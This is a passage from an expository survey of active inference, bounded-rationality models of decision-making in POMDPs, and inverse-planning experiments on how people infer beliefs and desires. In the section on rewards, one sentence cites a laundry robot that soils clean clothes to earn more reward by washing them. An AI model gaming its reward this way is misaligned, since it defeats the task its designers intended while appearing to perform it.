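The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ b') = Σₛ q(s) log(q(s)/b'(s)) measures how far q is from the exact Bayesian belief b', and it is zero only when they are equal. The other term, the surprise of the observation, does not depend on q, so lowering F brings q closer to b'. The agent can calculate F from the first expression without the heavy computation needed for the divisor.

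Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, then hears a growl from the left. The exact updated belief, 0.85, has a free energy of 0.693, which is the surprise of an observation with probability 0.5. Staying at 0.5 has a free energy of 1.030. If the agent can represent only the beliefs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, it will choose 0.9, which has a free energy of 0.704. With one action left, it would then be indifferent between listening and opening the right door, although under the exact belief opening has an expected reward 5.5 lower than listening.

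To choose a policy π, the agent minimises its expected free energy:

G(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(oₜ)] − Σₜ I(sₜ; oₜ)

The first term is the expected surprise of future observations relative to the goal distribution. In the second, I(sₜ; oₜ) is the expected information gain, the average divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its belief just before. Because this gain is subtracted from the loss, the agent seeks information.

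### Valuing information directly

A reward maximiser values information only if it might improve a later choice. An active predictor values information directly, which Levine describes as a substitute for planning ahead that takes less computation. The two values can differ greatly. The table compares the earlier figures for the value of a growl when one action remains after it with the growl's information gain, measured in nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms).

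| Probability that the tiger is on the left | Worth of the growl to a reward maximiser | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.85 | 5.72 | 0.15 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 0.995 | 0 | 0.01 |

Adding information gain to reward makes the scale of the rewards matter. Dividing every reward in the tiger problem by 1,000 doesn't change how a reward maximiser behaves. But an agent that maximises the sum of reward and information gain will now listen again even when it is 99.5% sure where the tiger is, because listening has a reward of −0.001 and yields about 0.007 nats of information. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, warns that information can distract agents from their task in this way unless the rewards are large enough.

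Wei also shows that the information-gain term partly makes up for an omission in expected free energy. The standard form scores fixed sequences of actions and ignores how the agent will update its beliefs along the way. Without the information-gain term, an agent that planned like this would see no benefit in listening before choosing a door.

Wei proves an upper bound on how much expected reward the agent loses compared with an optimal one, and the bound is smaller when the information term is included. However, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee better performance, and the proof assumes an information gain of at least 2 at every step. The tiger problem has only two hidden states, so its information gain cannot exceed 0.69 nats and the result does not cover it.

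A newer version of active inference, called sophisticated inference, accounts for future belief updates. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) compares the two versions when beliefs are exact and preferences are strong enough to outweigh information gain. Under these conditions, standard active inference maximises expected reward only when planning one step ahead, while sophisticated inference does so over any finite number of steps. Wei points out that information gain no longer has to make up for poor planning in sophisticated inference, so the information gain term represents a separate desire for information.

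### The dark-room objection

If an agent wants to avoid surprise, it seems it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, raise this objection against predictive processing, the theory that the mind's basic aim is to minimise its prediction errors. Hunger does not solve the problem, because someone lying in the dark can predict quite accurately that she will get hungrier, and so will not be surprised when she does.

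The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's own model, which includes expectations about how it lives. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) argues that most agents would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room. Levine's version makes the reply precise by separating the agent's goal distribution from its predictions. Suppose the creature that wants warmth is in a cave it knows is cold. The cold has no surprise relative to its prediction, but has a surprise of 2.303 at every step relative to its goal. The creature also learns nothing by staying, so both terms of expected free energy favour going somewhere warmer and less familiar.

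Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, use the information term to argue that an agent minimising free energy over a long period has to explore, even if this brings more surprises at first. The problem can also occur in artificial agents. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a learning agent that would have kept to the parts of its environment it could already predict, so its designers changed a parameter to make it prefer actions likely to improve its model.

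Sun and Firestone doubt that expectations about oneself explain much, because a suitable prediction could explain any behaviour. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not linger there, they presumably dance because they predict that they will not stay still. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) answer that goals are predictions held with high precision. Some are innate, and people acquire others by forming habits or adopting the expectations of those around them.

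Sun and Firestone (2020) reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that this reintroduces desires, because whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what the person wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation, not a feast. They also point out that people may try to prevent what they pessimistically predict. Someone who predicts she will drink too much tonight may ask her friends to stop her, whereas she would drink if she were trying to make her predictions come true.

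The drinker example is a serious problem for a theory that replaces beliefs and desires with a single kind of prediction. Levine's active predictor avoids this problem because it can give drunkenness a high probability in its forecast and a low one in its goal distribution. But the goal distribution then plays the same role as a reward function, so this answer to the dark-room objection keeps the distinction between beliefs and desires.

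The appeal to information leaves other cases unexplained. Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favourite song, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. These people do not seem to be improving their long-term predictions. Sun and Firestone also complain that Seth and colleagues do not say how long the long term is. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They call the free-energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, a framework rather than a testable hypothesis.

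Rewards have similar problems. One can invent a reward for any behaviour as easily as one can invent a prediction, and a reward maximiser can have its own version of the dark room problem. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a laundry robot that soils clean clothes to earn more reward by washing them.

### What free energy adds

Critics question whether active inference explains perception and action by the same principle, which is part of its appeal to supporters. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) shows that the standard expected free energy is not the expected value of a variational free energy. The usual derivation needs two approximations. If both held exactly, future observations would be independent of hidden states, so they would carry no information about those states and the second term of G would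 be zero. This derivation therefore does not justify the formula, although the formula may still be useful.

Kenny proposes minimising a single Kullback–Leibler divergence for both perception and choosing actions. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that existing methods mostly minimise expected free energy with special search procedures, although the theory suggests that choosing a policy should itself be a kind of inference.

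*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) defends the approach on different grounds, arguing that conventional learning schemes cannot capture information gain because it depends on beliefs that change with experience. This criticism is fair for agents that learn a fixed value for each state or observation, but not for POMDPs in general, because their values V(b) already depend on beliefs. The belief-dependent rewards of Araya and colleagues can also represent a direct desire for information.

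*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) describes active-inference agents that use the task's reward as their preference and drop the information terms whenever a reward is present. Minimising expected free energy then amounts to maximising expected reward.

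## Modelling agents that are not fully rational

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem has heard one growl from the left and has one action remaining. It opens the right-hand door, although listening would have had an expected reward 5.5 higher. An exact reward maximiser with a correct internal model would never do this. To describe such an agent with a POMDP, a modeller has to alter part of the model: how values lead to choices, what the agent assumes about the world, how it perceives rewards, how much it remembers, how it weighs the future, or how far ahead it plans.

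Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated human biases by altering one part of the Bellman equation at a time, with a parameter for the strength of each alteration. Their simulated people could see the state, but most of the altered rules also apply to agents that act on beliefs.

### Noisy choice

Softmax choice leaves the agent's beliefs, rewards and planning intact and makes only the final choice random. The probability of taking action a at belief b is

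π(a|b) = exp(βQ(b,a)) / Σₓ exp(βQ(b,x)).

The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the best one. The odds of taking a particular action instead of the best one are exp(−β × value loss).

With β = 0.5, the tiger agent opens the right door, which has a value loss of 5.5, about 6% of the time and almost never opens the left one. With β = 0.1, it opens the right door 37% of the time. Doubling every reward and halving β would not change these percentages, so an observer can infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from behaviour.

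The exponential in the Boltzmann choice rule follows from a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the version that *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* uses, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. Let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing an action over another that is worse by d. Comparing three actions in pairs gives ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. If there are only two actions, many other rules satisfy the condition.

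The condition is implausible when some actions are near-duplicates. Suppose the right door has ten handles, any of which opens it. If the modeller counts each handle as a separate action, the probability that the agent opens the right door rises from 6% to 39%, even though the agent's real options haven't changed. Economists avoid this with a "nested" version of the rule, in which the agent first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within that group.

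A multi-step problem raises a further question, because Q(b,a) assumes that the agent will act perfectly after its present noisy choice. One alternative replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a "soft" maximum:

V(b) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(b,a)).

An agent with these values likes having options. With β = 0.5, it values a choice between ten equally good doors at 4.6 more than one such door alone. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* interprets this bonus as the value of being able to choose.

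An agent that always chooses its best action can also look random to an observer who sees only some of the circumstances that affect its choices, such as whether it is in a hurry. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how econometricians derive the same softmax rule for such agents. The rule is exact if the unseen influences add to the action values independently and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution.

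Softmax choice is a poor model of systematic errors because it treats each choice as a separate random draw. Suppose the tiger agent faces the same decision on four evenings and opens the right-hand door every time. With β = 0.5, the chance of this is about 1 in 77,000. The rule still gives only a 6% chance that the agent will open that door on the fifth evening, though a sensible observer would expect it to.

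In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) propose applying the exponential rule to whole policies, so that the probability of a policy π is proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is its expected total reward. A person's past choices are then evidence about which policy they follow, as when a commuter has taken a longer route to work four days running. They tested this on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players make and deliver soup together. Their model predicted the players' actions far better than ordinary softmax choice, and about as well as a model trained to imitate large amounts of human play. However, they assumed they knew the players' reward function. Their method also gives a consistently terrible policy a very low prior probability, so it suits people who are already fairly close to optimal.

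Treating a systematic error as noise can mislead an observer. When Chan and colleagues inferred rewards from simulated people with biases, assuming that these people made only random errors sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour altogether.

### Wrong internal models and distorted rewards

The agent might instead open the right door because it thinks its hearing is 95% accurate. After one growl from the left, it believes with probability 0.95 that the tiger is there, so it expects a reward of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 from opening the right door. Its hearing is only 85% accurate, so the true expected reward is −6.5. The choice is still rational given the agent's belief, because opening the door has no value loss at that belief. Unlike a noisy agent, it will make this mistake every time.

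The same overconfidence does much less harm when the agent can listen as often as it likes. It then waits until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. It expects a total reward of about 7.5 but averages 4.0, compared with 5.2 for the best policy.

*Human irrationality* includes a rule for people who overestimate their control over events. They plan with the transition probabilities

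Tₙ(s'|s,a) = T(s'|s,a)ⁿ / Σₓ T(x|s,a)ⁿ,

where a value of n above 1 makes likely outcomes seem even likelier. With n = 2, a robot whose moves succeed 90% of the time would think they succeed 99% of the time. The same distortion of the observation probabilities, with n at about 1.7, would turn 85% accurate hearing into 95%.

Chan and colleagues model optimism by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value) and rescaling. With ω = 0.01 and this rule applied to the tiger's position, an agent that has heard one growl from the left treats the right door as 94% likely to be safe when it considers opening that door, and the left door as 35% likely to be safe when it considers opening the left. Exactly one door is safe, so any single belief state would give probabilities that add up to 100%. These add up to 129% because the optimist's beliefs depend on which action it is considering.

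Experience may not correct an agent's wrong internal model, because the agent's own actions determine what evidence it gets. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe a situation in which such errors can last. The agent's actions are the best ones given its belief, and of the beliefs it considers possible, it holds the one that best fits the evidence these actions produce. If it never considers the truth, it can settle permanently on a false belief. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to agents whose actions change the state, such as a monopolist who does not realise that demand changes over time.

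An agent can keep a false belief even when the truth is among the possibilities it considers. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) gives the example of an advertiser whose average sales are 10 plus 10 for each unit of advertising. The advertiser estimates both numbers, and in each period the number of units it buys equals its estimate of the sales each unit brings in. Suppose it comes to believe its baseline sales are 26 and each unit brings in 8. It then buys 8 units and predicts average sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. The true average at that level is also 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so it has no reason to revise either estimate.

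In a simulation, 2,000 advertisers began with the same prior, centred on the true values. After 5,000 periods, 56% overestimated their baseline and 44% underestimated it, and their estimates of the return had almost stopped changing. The advertisers differed only in the random variation in their sales, so their differences in confidence need not reflect differences in character.

People's actions can be sensible given what they believe about the world, even if those beliefs are wrong. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) estimated users' beliefs about how a system responds to their actions, and used those estimates to infer their goals more accurately. The evidence came from simulations and a study of only 12 people.

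An agent may also perceive its rewards in a distorted way. Following Kahneman and Tversky, Chan and colleagues replace a gain of r with log(1 + r) and a loss of r with −c log(1 + r), where a larger c means a stronger aversion to losses. This shrinks large amounts proportionally more than small ones, so the tiger becomes about 7 times as bad as listening instead of 100 times. With c = 1 and a belief of 0.85, the agent values opening the right door at 1.3 and listening at −0.7, so it opens the door.

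Chan and colleagues point out that this agent behaves exactly like one with different rewards. An observer can therefore easily mistake a bias for a preference.

### Limited memory

An agent with a full belief state never forgets anything useful. Suppose instead that the tiger agent can listen as often as it likes but remembers only the latest growl. Its best strategy is to open a door after the first growl, which earns an average reward of −7.5, compared with 5.2 for an agent with full memory. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models agents whose memory fades gradually and who apply Bayes's rule correctly to a corrupted record of what they saw.

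*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a famous example of limited memory. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

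A fixed rule has to give the same action at both exits. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. But suppose he continues with probability q at each exit. He gets home if he continues at the first and leaves at the second, and he reaches the motel if he continues at both. His expected reward is

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25. The best choice is q = 2/3, which gives 4/3 and beats both fixed rules. In an ordinary POMDP some fixed rule is always at least as good as any random one, because the agent can remember what it has done.

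The driver has to randomise afresh at each exit. If he tossed one coin in the bar and followed the result at every exit, he would get an average of 0 from always exiting and 1 from always continuing, which is less than he would get by always continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising along the way can do better than every fixed rule only when an agent can face the same decision twice without telling the two occasions apart. If the agent merely forgot something he had heard earlier, some fixed rule would be at least as good.

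They also think the example is paradoxical. A driver who follows the best plan reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. When he reaches an exit, he should therefore believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. If he then recalculates how often to continue from now on, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit.

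This recalculation assumes that he can change his behaviour at both exits at once. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict disappears if he treats his choice at the other exit as fixed. Leaving then gives him an expected reward of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, because a driver who passes the first exit and keeps to the plan has an expected reward of 2 at the second. Since the two actions are equally good, he has no reason to abandon the plan.

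Aumann, Hart and Perry agree in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, but they deny any paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein respond in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that they aimed to expose major problems with the usual model of imperfect recall. Either way, the best plan in the bar is to continue with probability 2/3.

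Attributing beliefs to the driver is also difficult. McGregor and colleagues show that some agents with limited abilities do as well as their abilities allow and still have beliefs that one can treat as updating in a Bayesian way. The driver's random policy is the best one available without memory, but no attribution of goals and beliefs fits it if the beliefs must update by their rule.

### Memory as a decision

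Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver cannot use anything to help him remember, so he never has to decide whether remembering is worth the trouble. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) includes this decision in the model. A structural causal decision process is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which affect which. A decision can depend only on variables with arrows leading into it, so an agent remembers an earlier observation only if the modeller includes a variable that stores it.

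In one example, a consumer can see how much money she has but not whether a change in her income is temporary or lasting. She carries a noisy estimate from one period to the next. Limiting the noise to a level r costs her 1/r, and she chooses both r and how much to spend.

Benthall and Lujan argue that POMDPs assume too much for problems like this. The usual way to solve a POMDP, by converting it to a belief MDP, assumes the agent can effortlessly keep a complete Bayesian summary of its history. Benthall and Lujan consider this unrealistic for many people and organisations, and conclude that no POMDP can represent the consumer's problem.

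They are right about the usual way of solving POMDPs, but their conclusion is too strong. A POMDP defines the agent's problem, not how the agent solves it. A modeller can include the contents of the consumer's memory in the state and then allow only policies that use the latest observation, which would include whatever she has stored. Computer scientists were already studying POMDPs with restricted policies in 2000. The modeller cannot combine this restriction with the usual solution, because a full belief state would restore everything she had forgotten.

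Structural causal decision processes have the advantage of showing what each decision depends on, which can differ between decisions. How well they describe real agents is still unknown, because Benthall and Lujan have not yet developed efficient methods for fitting them to data.

### Inconsistent preferences over time

People often reverse their preferences as a reward gets close, unlike agents with a constant discount factor. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Once the 30 days have passed, she will want to switch to the $100.

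Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's preference between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one as both draw nearer. It multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures the agent's impatience. With k = 1 and a step of one day, a payment of 100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and a payment of 110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about 3.4, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger payment. When the choice is between 100 now and 110 tomorrow, the payments are worth 100 and 55, so the agent takes the 100.

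The economist Robert Strotz showed that people who discount in this way make plans they later want to abandon. David Laibson introduced a simpler version, in which people discount more steeply between now and the next period than between later periods. Benthall and Lujan recount that, under this version, people save less than they would with a constant discount factor, even if they foresee their own impatience.

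How an impatient agent behaves depends on whether it foresees its own changes of mind. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, represent this by including the delay d in the action value:

Q(b,a,d) = r(b,a)/(1 + kd) + E[Q(b',a',d + 1)].

Here r(b,a) is the expected immediate reward, and a' is the action the agent expects to take next. Whenever the agent chooses, it uses the values for d = 0. A naive planner expects its later self to use the values for d + 1, as if it would still evaluate rewards as it does now. A sophisticated planner correctly expects its later self to use the values for d = 0.

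Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 4. The doughnut shop is two steps away and the café is two steps beyond it. With k = 1, the doughnut is worth 4/3 ≈ 1.3 to her at the start and the meal is worth 10/5 = 2, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the shop, the doughnut is worth 4 and the meal is worth only 10/3 ≈ 3.3. Alice is naive and did not foresee this, so she ends up with a doughnut.

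Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows that if she took the route past the shop, she would stop and eat a doughnut, which is worth 1.3 to her now. A six-step detour avoids the shop and makes the meal worth 10/7 ≈ 1.4, so she takes it. She would not need the detour if she could trust herself to keep walking.

Evans and colleagues built a computer model for interpreting behaviour that allows for these possibilities, as well as false beliefs and softmax noise. They compared its output with people's judgements in three experiments.

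In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had seen evidence that it preferred the café. Of four explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

In the second experiment, people knew nothing about the agent's preferences and could not assume that its information was accurate. Thirty-one people wrote their own explanations for a route like Alice's, and 40 did so for one like Beth's. False beliefs and ordinary preferences were now more common explanations than temptation. For example, some people suggested that the agent taking the long route had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. For each route, the model's three leading explanations were the same as people's. The model gave temptation less weight because temptation explains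 the routes only if the café is better than the doughnut shop by roughly the right amount.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat doughnuts twice and visit the café once, by the long route. Of these people, 54% inferred that the agent preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 59%. A model without time inconsistency would infer that the agent preferred doughnuts and treat the café visit as noise.

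These results are good evidence that people consider temptation as well as counting choices. They are weaker evidence that people's judgements are accurate, because the agent was a character in a diagram and had no real preferences to check them against. The third experiment also had a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way, so the true split could be even.

### Limited planning and costly attention

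Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality is that one should judge decisions relative to the information, time and computing power available to the decision-maker. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this to software agents, which must look for an adequate course of action because they generally cannot compute the best one, and must also decide how much time and money to spend on deciding.

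Computational rationality models an agent as maximising expected reward as well as its mental limits allow. A closely related approach, resource-rational analysis, subtracts a penalty for thinking from the reward. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes both approaches as promising but incomplete. It suggests making resource-rational analysis more mathematically explicit, and it describes a recent guide to building computationally rational models as giving relatively little attention to the limits on computation.

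Shallow search is a simple limit on planning. The agent calculates values only h steps ahead, ignores everything later, and repeats the calculation before each action. In the tiger problem with unlimited listening, an agent that looks one or two steps ahead opens a door too early, when it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. Looking three steps ahead is enough to find the best policy.

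Shallow search does much worse if the agent can also wait in silence for a reward of −0.5, as in the QMDP example. An agent that looks only one or two steps ahead will wait forever, because it must hear two growls before opening a door is worthwhile, and opening the door takes a third step. An agent that looks three steps ahead listens immediately, so searching slightly deeper can change behaviour completely.

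Rational inattention is the theory that agents choose what to pay attention to by weighing the value of information for their decisions against the cost of processing it. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites work on this theory by Christopher Sims, by Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, and by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay. In the standard version, the cost is a constant λ times the information gained, measured in nats.

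Suppose the tiger agent can choose how accurately to hear a single growl before its last action. It can still take the −1 for listening instead of opening a door. If it does pay attention, the best accuracy q satisfies

q/(1 − q) = exp(110/λ),

where 110 is the difference between the rewards for the safe door and the tiger's door. When λ is 15, the agent listens carefully enough to be right 99.9% of the time. This costs 10.3 and leaves it with −0.4 on average, which is still better than −1. When λ is 20, it pays no attention at all. And if meeting the tiger cost only 5, an agent with λ = 15 would settle for 73% accuracy.

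The formula for q is a softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 1/λ. Matějka and McKay proved the general result, in which each action's usual frequency also affects its probability. A rationally inattentive agent makes mistakes because avoiding them would take too much attention, so its mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The randomness in its choices comes from its belief, which it has chosen not to make more accurate. It acts well on that belief, whereas an agent following ordinary softmax choice sometimes acts badly on what it believes.

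### Does rationality within limits explain errors?

An agent that opens the right door after one growl might be noisy, overconfident, insensitive to the size of losses, or able to simulate only a few possible outcomes. Each account makes the agent's choice understandable. One reason to regard them as real explanations is that their predictions differ in other situations, such as when the penalty for meeting the tiger rises from 100 to 1,000.

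| Account of the agent | How often it opens the right door | How often if the tiger costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice with β = 0.5 | 6% | Almost never |
| Thinks its hearing is 95% accurate | Always | Never |
| Perceives rewards logarithmically, with c = 1 | Always | Always |
| Simulates each action five times | 44% | 44% |

An experimenter could tell these agents apart by varying the penalty. She could also look for the limit directly, by asking an agent how accurate its hearing is or by testing its memory in another task. Zhu and colleagues argue that much apparently irrational behaviour is a rational response to biased beliefs and limited abilities.

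An opposing view is that calling an agent rational within its limits only redescribes what it does. McGregor and colleagues prove that for every deterministic way of behaving, some combination of goals and beliefs makes it the only optimal one. An observer can always suppose that the agent believes any other action would destroy its chance of success. A modeller therefore learns nothing new just by finding some set of beliefs or limits under which an agent is rational. Making the account fit is even easier if the modeller can choose the agent's memory, depth of search, discounting and cost of attention after seeing its behaviour.

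Treating an agent as "rational within its limits" also leads to a regress, because working out the best use of limited thinking is itself a planning problem, and often a harder one than the original. A limited agent is therefore unlikely to solve it by reasoning. Evolution or long practice might have given the agent good shortcuts, but then "rational within its limits" describes what shaped the agent better than how the agent thinks.

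*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for richer models of bounded rationality but argues that they probably could not fully describe people, because human motivation is more than a utility function. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that attributing to an agent the belief that it must act exactly as it does would be uninformative. They suspect that a theory of limits may help to distinguish useful attributions from trivial ones, but they have not yet developed one.

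Attributing a limit to an agent explains its errors to the extent that the modeller can specify the limit in advance and use it to predict the agent's behaviour in new situations. This is easy to test with the absent-minded driver. If he takes the wrong exit because he cannot remember passing the first one, giving him a notepad to record each exit should get him home every time.

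## How people infer beliefs and desires from what others do

A POMDP predicts an agent's actions from its beliefs, rewards and limits. People watching someone act have to do the opposite and infer what she believes and wants from what she does. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that people do this by running a model of planning in reverse. They compared it to vision, which researchers often describe as inverse graphics because a graphics program turns a scene into an image, and the eye and brain have to recover the scene from the image.

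The agents in their 2009 experiments moved through mazes that they could see in full, so an observer only had to infer their goals. The 2011 paper on Harold added beliefs. In the notation used here, an observer who has watched the actions a₀ to aₙ should assign probabilities to the agent's initial belief b₀ and reward function r as follows:

P(b₀, r | a₀, …, aₙ) ∝ P(b₀, r) × π(a₀|b₀, r) × … × π(aₙ|bₙ, r)

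P(b₀, r) is the observer's prior, or how plausible that combination of belief and reward seemed before the agent acted. Each π is the probability that a planner with those beliefs and rewards would take the action the observer saw. It is usually calculated with a softmax choice rule, which allows for mistakes. The observer computes each later belief bₜ by updating b₀ with whatever the agent could have seen by then. The ∝ sign means the observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination of b₀ and r, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

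Several combinations of beliefs and desires may predict the same actions equally well, as with Harold's walk to the locked library. Which combination is more probable then depends on the prior. If Harold arrives at midnight on a Saturday, he is less likely to have expected the library to be open.

### A student looks for lunch

The 2011 and 2017 papers both use the same scene. A student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch the scene infer that he likes Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck appears in it.

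A simplified calculation shows how inverse planning gives the same answer. Suppose the student starts out nearly sure that the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing, and that he ranks the three trucks in one of six possible orders. The observer considers the 18 combinations of belief and ranking equally likely. A student who makes no mistakes will walk past the Korean truck only if he expects to find one he likes better. Six combinations fit this, and his favourite is Lebanese in three of them and Mexican in the other three. When he sees the Lebanese truck and turns back, he shows that he prefers Korean to Lebanese. This leaves only the combination in which he expected to find the Mexican truck and ranks Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese third.

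If the student instead makes the wrong choice 10% of the time at each of these two points, the observer gives the same combination a probability of 0.40 and no other combination more than 0.05.

### The food-truck experiments

In 2011, Baker and colleagues showed 78 short animations of this kind to 17 people at MIT and analysed the answers of 16, because one had misunderstood the instructions. The animations varied the student's starting point and route, the shape of the building, and whether a truck was in the far spot. Shading showed which parts of the campus the student could not see. After each animation, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

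Some animations stopped as soon as the student could see the far spot. Many participants found these confusing, so the 2011 analysis used only the 54 that ran to the end. The 2017 paper included the unfinished ones but left out five in which the student took a pointlessly long route. Its first experiment found similar results, but it is almost certainly a reanalysis of the 2011 experiment rather than a replication, since the number of animations and the details of the participants match exactly.

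In a new second experiment in 2017, Baker and colleagues analysed the answers of 176 people recruited online. Participants saw 19 paths that a person walked, but could not see where the three food carts were. They knew that the walker preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. For each path, they rated the probability of each of the six possible cart arrangements.

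In one path, the person sees the cart in the north, goes to look at the one in the west, then returns to the north without checking the east. He would have checked the east if the Afghani cart could still have been there, so it must have been in the west, and closed. He must then have gone back for the Burmese cart in the north, which leaves the Colombian one in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, matching the model's inference.

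Baker and colleagues compared inverse planning with four simpler models. In one, the agent always knows where every truck is, as in an ordinary MDP. In another, the agent never updates its initial belief, and in a third, walking does not reduce the agent's reward. The last leaves out mental states and predicts ratings from whether the agent moves towards or away from each truck. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

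| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 | Cart locations, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Agent never updates its belief | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| Walking costs nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

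Inverse planning models match people's judgements about others' beliefs less well than their judgements about desires. Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer because actions often directly show what someone wants. For example, when a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, her movement shows that she wants a drink more directly than it shows what she thinks is in the glass.

Belief ratings also depended more on the details of each scene than desire ratings did. If the student has to walk a long way to see the far spot, he must have been fairly confident of finding something good there, so small changes to the building affect what an observer should conclude about his beliefs. Desire ratings depended almost entirely on which of seven basic stories the animation showed, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back". Within each type of story,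 the model's predictions explained essentially none of the remaining variation in desire ratings and only a little of it in belief ratings. The correlation of 0.91 for desires therefore mainly reflects how well the model predicts differences between the seven stories.

The motion cues predicted beliefs as well as inverse planning did, which weakens the first experiment as evidence that people reason about mental states. However, the cue-based model had ten weights fitted to the participants' ratings, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation within each. It also did much worse in the second experiment, even with 48 newly fitted weights. Inverse planning accounted for both experiments with the same principles, although Baker and colleagues adjusted its softmax parameter each time.

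### Agents who make mistakes

In the 2011 study, most of the largest disagreements between the model and people came from the five animations with a pointlessly long route. No belief or desire could make the route sensible, so the model could explain it only as a series of random slips. People also make mistakes that aren't random, such as when someone locks herself out of her house because she didn't think about her keys until the door had shut.

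Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, modelled observers who expect agents to make mistakes. The agents being observed can see everything, so they have no false beliefs, but they can go wrong in three ways. They plan only a limited number of steps ahead, carry out that partial plan and then plan again. They sometimes do something other than what they intended. And they can temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one, as when somebody misspells a word.

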